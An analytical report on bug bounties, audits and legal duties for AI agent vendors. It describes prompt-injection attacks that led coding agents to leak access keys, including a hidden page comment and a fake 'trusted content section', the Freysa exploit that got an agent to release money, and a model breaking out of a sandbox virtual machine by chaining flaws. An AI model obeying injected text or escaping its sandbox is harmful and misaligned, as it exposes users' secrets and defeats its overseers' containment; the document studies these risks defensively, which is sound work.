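The survey of 264 companies found only 14 mentions of prompt injection, 10 of which were acceptances. A company may still fix AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, didn't mention them in its policy, yet it fixed and announced a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

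In the table, policies accept a flaw in 91% of mentions when they define it by the security goal it violates, such as keeping one customer's data from another. They accept prompt injection less consistently, even though it is often a way of reading someone else's data. Researchers would do well to describe the data they accessed before explaining how they accessed it.

Rewards for AI flaws also vary. Of the 33 bounties that made these rewards public, 20 used the same price list as for conventional flaws. Of the other 13, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional one. OpenAI's later Safety programme, which has a $7,500 limit, resembles the four that paid less.

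Eight vendors excluded reports for not demonstrating enough harm, which is the most persuasive reason vendors gave. Google pointed out that a jailbreak may affect only the session of the person who performs it, and that if someone persuades a chatbot to be rude to them, no other user is harmed. This reasoning doesn't hold for agents that read strangers' text, because then the attacker and the victim are different people.

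Seven vendors described the behaviour as expected. That is sometimes true, as when people reported to OpenClaw that an agent runs commands. But GitHub made a similar argument about Guan's attack on its Copilot agent, calling the problem a known architectural limitation. Engineers may well have known about it, but the developer who assigned a task to Copilot and lost a secret key probably didn't.

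Five vendors objected that attacks weren't reproducible. That was reasonable when someone had to type each prompt by hand, but repeated automated trials can now measure an attack's success rate with little effort. Four others accepted the risk because they considered it low. A company can reasonably make that choice for its own systems, but it ought to tell its customers when it makes the choice for them.

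Two vendors, including OpenAI, said that such flaws couldn't be fixed directly. In all three of Guan's attacks, the agent had secrets and powerful tools in the same place where it read text from strangers. Engineers can't write a patch that makes a model immune to manipulation, but they can change the software around it to keep the secrets and tools separate from that text.

The companies' existing bounties also weaken this last argument. OpenAI (2026) runs a private programme that pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats all of its biological safety questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for something similar. Both work because the companies define success in advance. They could do the same for agents, for example by planting a fake password in a test mailbox and paying anyone who gets the agent to reveal it.

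### Flaws that vendors paid for but did not announce

With help from the Johns Hopkins researchers Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, Guan got the attack to work on three companies' agents. In Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles routine coding tasks, a fake "trusted content section" led the agent to publish its own access key. For GitHub's Copilot agent, Guan hid the instructions in a comment that the software could read but people couldn't see on the page. That attack worked only after a developer assigned the task to the agent, while the other two started automatically.

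| Vendor | Payment | Known response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Blocked one command and updated its documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Added warnings to the agent's standing instructions, but left its tools unchanged |
| GitHub | $500 | First said it couldn't reproduce the flaw, later paid and called it a known limitation |

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports the payments, which are almost useless as a measure of danger. Anthropic paid the least, for a flaw it rated 9.4. The amount matches its current rate for reports that lead to a change in documentation, but those rules date from May 2026, six months after the payment, and Anthropic had also changed the software.

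According to The Next Web, none of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE. Security teams use programs that check their installed software against lists of CVEs. These programs won't report a flaw that has no CVE, so a company that has pinned its tools to an old, vulnerable version may keep running it for years. Users learned about these flaws because Guan published them.

A company can have good reasons not to assign a CVE. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns them for flaws in software it distributes, but not for flaws on its own servers. When a company fixes its own servers, every customer gets the fix at once and has nothing to install. OpenAI's policy also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other unsafe model behaviour. A hosted agent could therefore have dozens of flaws that earned bounties and were fixed, but no CVEs, so CVE counts are a bad way to compare hosted products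 with installed ones.

The server argument doesn't fit Guan's cases well, because developers add these tools to their own GitHub projects and can choose which version to run. Prompt injection is also specific enough for an advisory. Cursor published one, and Anthropic's MCP server for Git, which tracks code changes, has had three CVEs. The vendors may have felt that an advisory would imply a complete fix, which they didn't have. They could have said so in the advisory and told users to keep secrets away from the agent.

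Private bounties can be even less informative. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even flaws the company has fixed. This secrecy is easier to justify for flaws that could expose information about biological weapons than for flaws that let a browser leak email. If an agent vendor used the same terms for ordinary security flaws, its customers could learn only that a bounty existed.

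### Competitions that count the failures

Public prize competitions can count every attempt, including the ones that fail, because the organisers supply the agents. Bounties lack this count.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports on a competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded. The researchers then tried some of the strongest attacks on 19 models. Nearly all of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

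A successor competition focused on instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as emails and code. Contestants also had to keep the user from noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, with 8,648 successes (about 3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

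A bounty could have produced the same 8,648 successes without anyone knowing whether they took 10,000 attempts or 10 million. Counting the attempts lets a buyer see that one model was about 17 times harder to attack than another under the same conditions. Even at the lowest success rate, 0.5%, 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

These percentages cover every attack that contestants sent, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 50% rule, which concerns how reliably a single attack works. A contestant who finds a working attack may use it repeatedly, and a beginner may submit hundreds of attempts that fail. The agents also ran in scenarios built for the contest, without the full set of permissions, filters and approval steps in a finished product. A competition is therefore good for comparing models, but it is much weaker evidence about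 whether a particular company's agent is safe to connect to a mailbox.

Short hacking challenges that companies run for publicity deserve more suspicion. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier explained most of the problems in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998). The sponsor picks the target and the rules, the prize is often too small to interest experts, and nobody knows how much serious work went into the attempts. If no one wins, the sponsor advertises the product as unbeaten.

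Freysa, an online game from November 2024, shows how little a series of failed attacks can prove about an agent's security. Its designers gave an AI agent control of a pot of money and told it never to hand the money over. Players paid for each message they sent, and the fees increased the prize. The first 481 messages failed. By the rule of three, that would put the upper bound on the success rate per message at about 0.6%. The 482nd message got the agent to treat its function for sending money as one for receiving it, and the player won about $47,000.

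## Do laws or industry agreements require outside checks?

As of December 2026, no general law in the European Union or the United States requires agent vendors to let outside specialists test their products for security flaws. The EU now requires vendors of installed software to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 it will also require them to have a disclosure policy. The agreements that call for outside auditors are voluntary and mostly concern AI models and the companies that develop them.

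| Rule or agreement | Who it applies to | Start | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duty | Manufacturers that supply software commercially in the EU | 11 September 2026 | None, but they must report exploited flaws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | The same manufacturers, with lighter duties for some open-source organisations | 11 December 2027 | A disclosure policy for every product, and an outside assessment for a few kinds |
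| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Model developers | August 2025 | None in the Act; its voluntary code usually calls for outside evaluation of the model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring | Expected in December 2027 | Usually none |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | January 2026 | None, but they must disclose how they use outside evaluators |
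| White House Accord | Six companies | Signed September 2026 | An assessment of the company's internal controls |
| Paris Call | Companies that signed | November 2026 | Evaluation of models "where appropriate" |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that manufacturers supply commercially in the EU.

The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect first, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must then send them a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of the attack and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have a similar timetable. The manufacturer must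 also inform affected users, and the duty covers products that were already on the market.

The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM is a good test of this rule because the Act counts putting malicious code into a product as a severe incident. If LiteLLM counts as a manufacturer, it had 24 hours from learning of the compromised release to send its first warning. It had no such duty during a similar attack in March.

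Guan's attacks on the three coding agents would not have triggered the duty at any time. The Act counts a flaw as exploited only if a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration isn't enough. A vendor can therefore know about a critical flaw for months without having to report it to the authorities.

The Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess their product's risks, test it regularly, keep a list of its software components and supply security updates. They will also need a disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. Piao and colleagues found no public reporting channel at 36% of the AI companies they studied. Any of those companies that supply software covered by the Act will have to create one. The Act permits bug bounties but doesn't require them.

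Once a fix is available, the manufacturer will have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and the affected versions. Guan's three vendors made no such announcement. A company that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The rule against releasing products with known exploitable vulnerabilities is hard to apply to AI agents, because prompt injection is a known weakness and no vendor has a complete fix for it. Read literally, the rule could keep every browser agent off the EU market. Regulators are unlikely to go that far, because the requirement depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, which lets a vendor argue that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. Unless the product needs an outside assessment, the vendor also decides whether that argument is good enough.

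### Which products need an outside assessor?

For most products, the manufacturer will do its own assessment and declare that the product complies. The Act is stricter with product categories it lists as "important", two of which matter for agents.

Browsers are in the lower class of important products, which almost certainly includes Comet and OpenAI's Atlas. A manufacturer can assess its own browser if it fully applies the official European standards for that category, or an equivalent such as a European cybersecurity certificate. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the browser.

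Container runtimes and hypervisors, which isolate programs from the rest of a machine, are in the higher class and always need assessment by an outside body. Some agent sandboxes isolate programs in the same way. But a product's class depends on its core function, so a coding agent doesn't count as a container runtime just because it includes a sandbox. A company that sells the sandbox separately could well need the assessment.

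Even a compulsory assessment may involve little testing of the product. The manufacturer can have the outside body examine the product's design or focus on the company's quality system. The second option has some of the weaknesses of a compliance certificate. Makers of open-source products in either class can also assess themselves if they publish their technical documentation.

### Where do a harness and an MCP server fall?

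It depends on whether people install the software and whether someone supplies it commercially.

A harness that runs on the user's computer is a product under the Act, but an agent that exists only as a website generally isn't. The European Union also counts cloud processing as part of an installed product if the manufacturer is responsible for the processing and the product needs it for one of its functions. Anthropic's servers would therefore probably count as part of Claude Code. If a small company sells a harness that calls the same model through Anthropic's public interface, the model falls outside that product because it is another company's service. An assessment of that harness could therefore leave out the model, which is the component most exposed to prompt injection.

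Web-only agents such as HubSpot's Breeze fall under a different EU law, the NIS2 directive, if the provider is at least medium-sized. NIS2 covers how the company manages security risks and reports serious incidents, so its scope is closer to that of a SOC 2 report than a product test.

Free software also counts as commercially supplied if the vendor uses it to make money from other services, or requires personal data for reasons other than improving the software's security or compatibility. A free coding agent that leads users to a paid model subscription would almost certainly count. LiteLLM's paid edition clearly would, and its free edition probably would too, though the company could argue otherwise.

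An MCP server could fall in several places:

- A company that offers an installable connector to support its paid service is a manufacturer.
- A volunteer who publishes a connector and makes no money from it has no duties under the Act, even if thousands of companies use it.
- If someone hosts the connector online and users install nothing, it is usually a service and not a product. It may still count as part of the host's own installed product.

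The Act has an intermediate category for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A foundation that supports a popular agent framework could qualify. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't need an outside assessment and can't put the EU's CE mark of conformity on the software.

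These classifications follow from the text, and no court has tested them on an AI agent. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act, CRA Compliance, CE Marking and Reporting*, a commercial compliance guide, says the European Commission did not issue draft guidance on scope until March 2026.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two sets of cybersecurity duties, and neither focuses on agent infrastructure.

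Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have these duties as model developers, but a company that only builds a harness around one of their models generally doesn't.

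A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets developers demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. These evaluations cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The code's security measures are mostly meant to stop thieves from copying the model, so a developer could follow all of them and still sell an agent that leaks email.

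The second set of duties applies more directly to hijacked agents. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must make them resistant to outsiders who try to change their behaviour or output. That wording covers prompt injection. But most agents aren't high-risk unless someone sells them for such a use, and most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers backed a delay to December 2027.

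Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

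### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed an accord they called "morally binding." Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised. The first is internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and keep the models from accessing technical systems "in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then independently assesses whether they work, and an independent committee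 of the board receives the reports.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will also aim to meet by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

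Oddly, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will need. The company writes those standards itself. The auditor only has to check whether the controls operate as intended, as in a SOC 2 Type II examination.

An auditor could still decide to look at prompt injection, because a model that follows instructions on a malicious web page and opens the user's mailbox has arguably accessed a system in an unintended way. But the published terms don't require anyone to try this attack, and they don't mention connectors, gateways or approval prompts.

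They also don't specify who may do the work. Desai (2026), in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, objects that the accord doesn't define an auditor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could, for instance, assess controls it had helped design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would benefit from strict entry requirements, but the objection is sound. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the factories missed most of the violations, and the accord has no safeguard against the same problem.

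Anthropic had already chosen evaluators before the December meeting. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the nonprofit METR would get access similar to an employee's and publish its risk assessments. Publishing them is better than reporting privately to the board. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators. But the announcement is about the risks of building frontier models, so the results may contain little about whether Claude's browser extension can resist a hostile page.

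### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is even looser. Its text, published as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company can therefore skip an outside test it considers inappropriate without breaking its promise.

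The Dutch government lists nine national governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signatories to the agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the agreement lacks effective enforcement.

In a more promising commitment that has had less attention, the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, with a shared public repository that could include stress-test results. The text gives no date for the repository, but if it covered agents as well as models, buyers could compare products without relying on each vendor's choice of test.

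### US standards for agents

American standards for agent security are at an early stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and its AI centre are mainly responsible for developing them. In January 2026 the centre asked for public comments on how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. NIST has also proposed versions of its general catalogue of security controls tailored to organisations that use agents.

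A standard would need to specify how strong an attacker vendors must test against, because a rule that only told them to "test for prompt injection" would let them choose a weak attack. In January 2025 the centre's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, reported on attempts to hijack an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. In a related test, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

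The centre's independence is now in question. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials at the centre, since renamed CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private vendors in any case, though customers can require it in their contracts.

### Who has a binding duty today?

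Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Perplexity has to report exploited flaws in its Comet browser if it supplies Comet commercially in the EU. The same rule applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their installed agents, and probably to LiteLLM for its gateway. The Act doesn't currently require any of them to commission an audit of these products. From December 2027, Perplexity will need an outside assessment of Comet if it doesn't fully apply the European standards for browsers or an accepted equivalent.

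OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have binding duties as model developers under the EU AI Act and SB 53. Their promise under the White House Accord to hire auditors is not legally binding. Microsoft, Perplexity, HubSpot and LiteLLM aren't among the accord's six companies and haven't made that promise.

A volunteer who maintains a free MCP server has no duty under any of these rules, now or in December 2027. From that date, a company that builds the server into a commercial product will have to check its security and tell the volunteer about any flaws it finds.

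## Why do many vendors have neither?

Lack of money is a convincing explanation for why volunteers have neither an audit nor a bounty. It doesn't explain why large companies have neither, since some offer a bigger reward for reporting a single flaw than a short audit is likely to cost. Several companies have restricted their bounties because they received too many AI-generated reports, but that isn't a reason to skip an audit. The best explanation for companies that could afford both is that few customers insist on either. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because vendors seldom explain why they don't have an audit or a bounty.

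### What would it cost?

Audit firms usually quote for each job and rarely publish prices, so the best public guide to an audit's cost is the time it takes. Trail of Bits spent three person-weeks auditing OpenClaw as part of Patch the Planet, a program in which it normally gives each selected project one engineer for a week.

If a firm charged $10,000 for a week of a specialist's time, OpenClaw's audit would cost $30,000, or $60,000 at twice the rate. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for one exceptional flaw, so it could easily afford either amount, but a volunteer who gives software away probably couldn't.

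The cost of a bounty is harder to predict. GitHub (2026) replaced its wide reward ranges with fixed amounts for reports made from 27 July 2026:

| Severity | Reward for anyone | Reward for invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

At the lower rates, rewards for the 24 flaws in OpenClaw's audit would have come to roughly what the audit itself might cost:

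(2 × $5,000) + (16 × $2,000) + (6 × $250) = $43,500

An audit has a fixed price, but an unlimited bug bounty on a popular new product could bankrupt a small project. OpenClaw, for example, published 535 security advisories in less than four months in early 2026. At GitHub's bounty rates, these would have cost $133,750 even if all had been low severity, and more than $1 million if all had been medium. A project can reduce this risk by covering only one component or by closing the bounty when a set budget runs out.

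Sponsors sometimes pay instead of the vendor. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit, raises money for audits of open-source projects and arranges them. The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund offers money, tools and training, and OpenClaw was one of 50 projects in its fourth session. Patch the Planet has 72 codebases under review. These schemes favour software that many people already depend on, and Trail of Bits says almost exactly that when it invites applications. The maintainer of an obscure MCP server can't afford an audit and is unlikely to be chosen for a free one.

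### OpenClaw's missing budget

OpenClaw is a good test of whether a lack of money explains the gap, because its finances changed quickly. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By February 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Policy* described it as a labour of love with "no bug bounty program and no budget for paid reports". The project still asked people to report flaws privately, preferably with a fix. At that point, there was little reason to doubt that it had no bounty because it lacked money.

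By the summer, OpenClaw belonged to a non-profit foundation with paid staff. OpenClaw named six engineers and four operations staff when it announced the foundation. The University of Michigan was the largest donor, and OpenAI was another major one. Tencent had also assigned full-time maintainers to work on security and stability, and Nvidia had contributed engineering time. Yet OpenClaw didn't mention a bounty in the announcement, and when it later published a much longer version of its policy, it kept the sentence about having no budget for one.

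A foundation with such donors could probably pay for a small bounty, so lack of money no longer seems to be the full explanation. A better explanation is that OpenClaw was already getting most of what a bounty buys. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, it received 1,309 unpaid reports through GitHub's security advisory system, or about 12 a day.

The people who reported flaws in OpenClaw wanted rewards other than bounties. AISLE, a company that sells AI flaw-finding, counted 15 credits for itself on the first 73 published advisories and advertised itself as the leading source of OpenClaw disclosures. The account "vincentkoc" came second with nine. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, Vincent Koc recalls that Steinberger had ignored him, so he tried security as a way to get noticed. Koc is now the foundation's chief architect.

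OpenClaw may well do more good by paying engineers to repair flaws than by paying for reports. Steinberger more or less argues this when he complains that the security industry rewards disclosure and not repair. The argument doesn't apply to most projects, because researchers have little to gain professionally from finding a flaw in an obscure connector, whereas Steinberger calls OpenClaw the most-watched AI agent project in the world.

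The project eventually got an audit through Patch the Planet. OpenAI backs that programme, donates to the foundation and employs Steinberger, so the audit was not fully independent. Its 24 published findings are still a reason to take it seriously.

### A release every two days

Before version 2.0, OpenClaw had made 106 releases in 230 days, or one every 2.2 days on average. At that rate, nine or ten new versions would have come out while a single specialist spent three weeks reviewing the code. An audit completed the day before version 2.0 came out would have missed the more than 16,000 proposed code changes in that release, which came from 933 contributors and made up about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted.

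Frequent releases quickly make an audit out of date, and this problem is probably worse for AI agents than for most software. But frequent releases are also a reason to test more often, and a bounty covers each new version from the day it appears. Having neither an audit nor a bounty is therefore the least suitable choice for a vendor that releases every two days.

Vendors can also give auditors code that changes less often. One of the two OpenClaw releases with the audit's fixes, 2026.7.33, is a long-term support version, according to ClawBeat. Projects generally limit such versions to fixes, so an audit of one stays useful for longer. OpenClaw has also moved features from its core program into plugins, which leaves less core code to examine, although someone still has to check the plugins.

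The release pace is also partly a choice. OpenClaw went nearly seven weeks without a release before version 2.0 because the maintainers wanted to be sure that upgrading wouldn't break people's existing agents. A project that can wait that long can also make time for a security review.

### Is a hijacked agent broken?

Vendors disagree about whether prompt injection is a flaw in their product. OpenAI pays for a report of a hijacked agent if the attack works often enough. It also accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is "plausible and material".

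GitHub would probably reject a report about a malicious web page that the user had asked an agent to read. In a May 2026 post about its bounty, GitHub said that users share responsibility for prompt injection through content they chose to give an AI tool, because "the user decided to trust that content". The post treats malicious code in a project that the user copied the same way. That reasoning is fair when a programmer runs a stranger's code without reading it, but much weaker when someone asks for a summary, since people ask for summaries of things they haven't read. In Guan's attack on GitHub's own Copilot agent, a person reading the page couldn't even see the instructions.

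OpenClaw tells researchers to assume that hostile text can manipulate the model. It relies on the software around the model for security, such as logins, sandboxes and approval steps, and counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the injection gets past one of these. This is sound engineering, because no vendor can make a model immune to such text.

Default settings are part of the problem. OpenClaw leaves its sandbox off unless the user turns it on, and it rejects reports that show only that commands then run directly on the user's machine. Someone who keeps the default settings and loses files to a malicious web page may therefore have no flaw to report. OpenClaw defends its design by saying that each agent serves one trusted person. This addresses the risk of sharing an agent with an untrustworthy colleague, but not the risk from someone who writes a malicious page and was never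 a trusted user.

These disagreements explain why many bounties exclude prompt injection, the most characteristic attack on agents, but not why a vendor would have no bounty or audit at all. GitHub runs a bounty even though it refuses most prompt injections, and Trail of Bits found 24 problems in OpenClaw that its maintainers agreed were flaws. Even a vendor that considers every hijacking the user's fault has other code that outsiders could check, such as its login code.

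### Twelve reports a day

OpenClaw's maintainers published 535 of its 1,309 reports and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. Reports labelled "critical" were the least reliable, and just over one in eight of them was real. Checking all 1,309 reports at half an hour each would take about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, which is more than five times as long as the audit took.

OpenClaw describes the change from the maintainers' side. Maintainers used to stop all other work when a security report arrived so they could reproduce the flaw, fix it and release a new version. A project can manage that five times a year, but not fifteen times a day. Steinberger mentions that curl, a widely used data transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of technical-sounding reports that contained nothing exploitable.

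Much richer organisations have had the same problem. In May, GitHub reported a sharp rise in submissions without a working demonstration and said some other companies had closed their programmes entirely. It began sending branded merchandise instead of money for reports that lead to a minor improvement but reveal no significant risk. In July it introduced the two reward scales above. A researcher can join the better-paid group with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. Newcomers get up to four submissions to establish a record. GitHub didn't say how many reports it received, so outsiders can't tell how bad its queue had become.

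Apple limited how many reports each researcher can have open at once. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, dates the change to June, although it became widely known only in August. Apple hasn't disclosed the limit, and researchers who reach it reportedly wait 30 days to file again. According to 9to5Mac, Apple blamed "the growing volume of AI-generated security submissions across the industry" and said researchers can easily ask for a higher limit.

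Such a limit can shut out researchers with serious findings. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), the startup Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks. One exploit could have given an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but Bynario couldn't report it because it had reached Apple's limit after five reports that year. Apple contacted Bynario after the Financial Times took up the story. GitHub's rule seems better designed because it restricts people by their record, not merely by how much they send.

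Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026, months after GitHub cut its public ones. HackerOne has reported rapid growth in the number of bounties that cover AI, though it makes money by hosting bounties and so has an incentive to describe them as thriving. It also stands to gain from the flood of reports, because companies need help sorting them, and OpenAI names it as a partner for that work in Patch the Planet.

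The work of handling reports is therefore a good reason for a small project not to pay for them. It is a weaker reason for a famous project, since OpenClaw was flooded with reports without offering a bounty. It doesn't apply to audits, because auditors check their findings before delivering them, and that checking is the work that overwhelms maintainers. One maintainer told Trail of Bits that other AI-generated reports were usually right that a bug existed but almost always misunderstood the project's security model.

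### Customers who don't ask

OpenClaw's growth suggests that an audit matters little to most users. The foundation was counting 4.5 million new agents per week before the audit's results came out. Steinberger recalls that many people called the software insecure but others "used it anyway, loved it", and that companies eventually ran it in production.

Some users resist security measures. People complained when the maintainers tightened the limits on which files an agent could reach. A month of security work may make a product less convenient in ways users notice every day, while they notice the added protection only if something goes wrong.

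Business customers usually ask for a compliance certificate as evidence of security. Delve first quoted deepdelver's company $15,000 for SOC 2, which would also buy about a week of a security specialist's time. The certificate wins contracts and the specialist's work may not, so the certificate is the rational purchase for a startup, even if the specialist would do more for the product's users.

OpenClaw's business partners, including Atlassian, were more demanding and pressed it on isolating users from one another, handling secrets and keeping auditable records. This is some evidence that large customers aren't generally indifferent to security. But these companies were asking for features they needed to use the software, and OpenClaw doesn't mention any request for a published audit.

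None of this proves that weak demand causes the shortage of audits. A stronger test would be to collect the security questionnaires that large buyers send to agent vendors and count how many require a code audit or a penetration test of the agent. If most do, many more audits exist than vendors have made public.

### Headlines and lawsuits

Vendors also have reason to fear what an examination might turn up. In *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. OpenClaw complains that the researchers gave the agents full administrator rights, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what an ordinary user gets. The researchers later added a short acknowledgement about the guardrails, but the headlines stayed the same.

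The complaint is only partly right. OpenClaw runs without a sandbox by default, so that is the setup an ordinary user gets.

OpenClaw still published hundreds of advisories and the results of its audit after the bad press. Fear of publicity better explains why vendors keep audits private than why they don't commission them, since a company can pay for an audit without publishing it. A bounty may even reduce the risk of bad headlines. Anthropic, for example, asks researchers to stay silent until it gives written permission, a condition that doesn't bind anyone who hasn't accepted its terms.

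Legal worries could discourage companies from commissioning audits. If auditors report a flaw and the company leaves it unrepaired, anyone who later sues can use the report to show that the company knew. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will prohibit releasing products with known exploitable flaws. On its own, this rule would give manufacturers a reason not to look for flaws, but the Act removes most of that incentive by also requiring regular tests. It is unknown whether legal worries have stopped any agent vendor from hiring auditors, and a vendor that avoided an audit for this reason would be unlikely to disclose it.

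### Reasons and excuses

| Explanation | Large company | Small company with paying customers | Unpaid volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an audit | An excuse | A real burden, though many could afford a week | A good reason, unless a sponsor pays |
| Fast releases | A reason to test more often | The same | The same |
| Disagreement over prompt injection | Explains narrow bounties, not missing ones | The same | The same |
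| Cost of handling reports | Justifies limits on a bounty | Can justify having no bounty | A good reason to have no bounty |
| Weak demand | Probably the main reason | Probably the main reason, since certificates use up the money | Matters less, because nobody is buying |
| Fear of headlines or lawsuits | Better at explaining secrecy | Possible, with little evidence | Possible, with little evidence |

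The volunteers' reasons reinforce each other. A maintainer with a day job can't pay for an audit, can't read twelve reports a day, and has no contract that depends on doing either. Most of the explanations don't apply to a large company, which has the money, employs people who can sort reports, and can hire auditors whatever it thinks about prompt injection. Perplexity had Comet's AI features audited before launch, so even a company in a hurry to release a new kind of browser could make time for an audit.

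Small companies are the hardest to judge. A startup that charges businesses to connect an agent to their mailboxes is asking for a lot of trust, and a week of specialist review costs little compared with a few engineers' salaries. If the startup can pay for a compliance certificate every year, it can probably afford to have its product examined at least once.

### Cheap searching, expensive repairs

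Finding flaws in code takes much less work with AI than it used to. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark for this task, models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service, OSS Scanner, periodically scans open-source projects for free if their maintainers sign up. Trail of Bits reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber took one day to build a set of automated tests for zlib, a common compression library, which would once have taken skilled researchers weeks.

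Attackers can use similar tools, so a vendor that doesn't search its own code for flaws is increasingly leaving that search to others. Trail of Bits asked a later model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to break out of a virtual machine of the kind vendors use to sandbox agents. It escaped three times, and the third time it found three previously unknown flaws by itself and combined them.

Checking the results is still slow. In six months, Anthropic's models produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws in important software, and people reviewed about 6,000 of them. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two more years. Anthropic also says that open-source projects now receive high-quality AI reports instead of mostly worthless ones, but GitHub and Apple were still complaining about worthless ones in the summer of 2026. Both accounts can be true, because expert-checked results from a strong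 model are very different from a weaker model's output pasted straight into a form.

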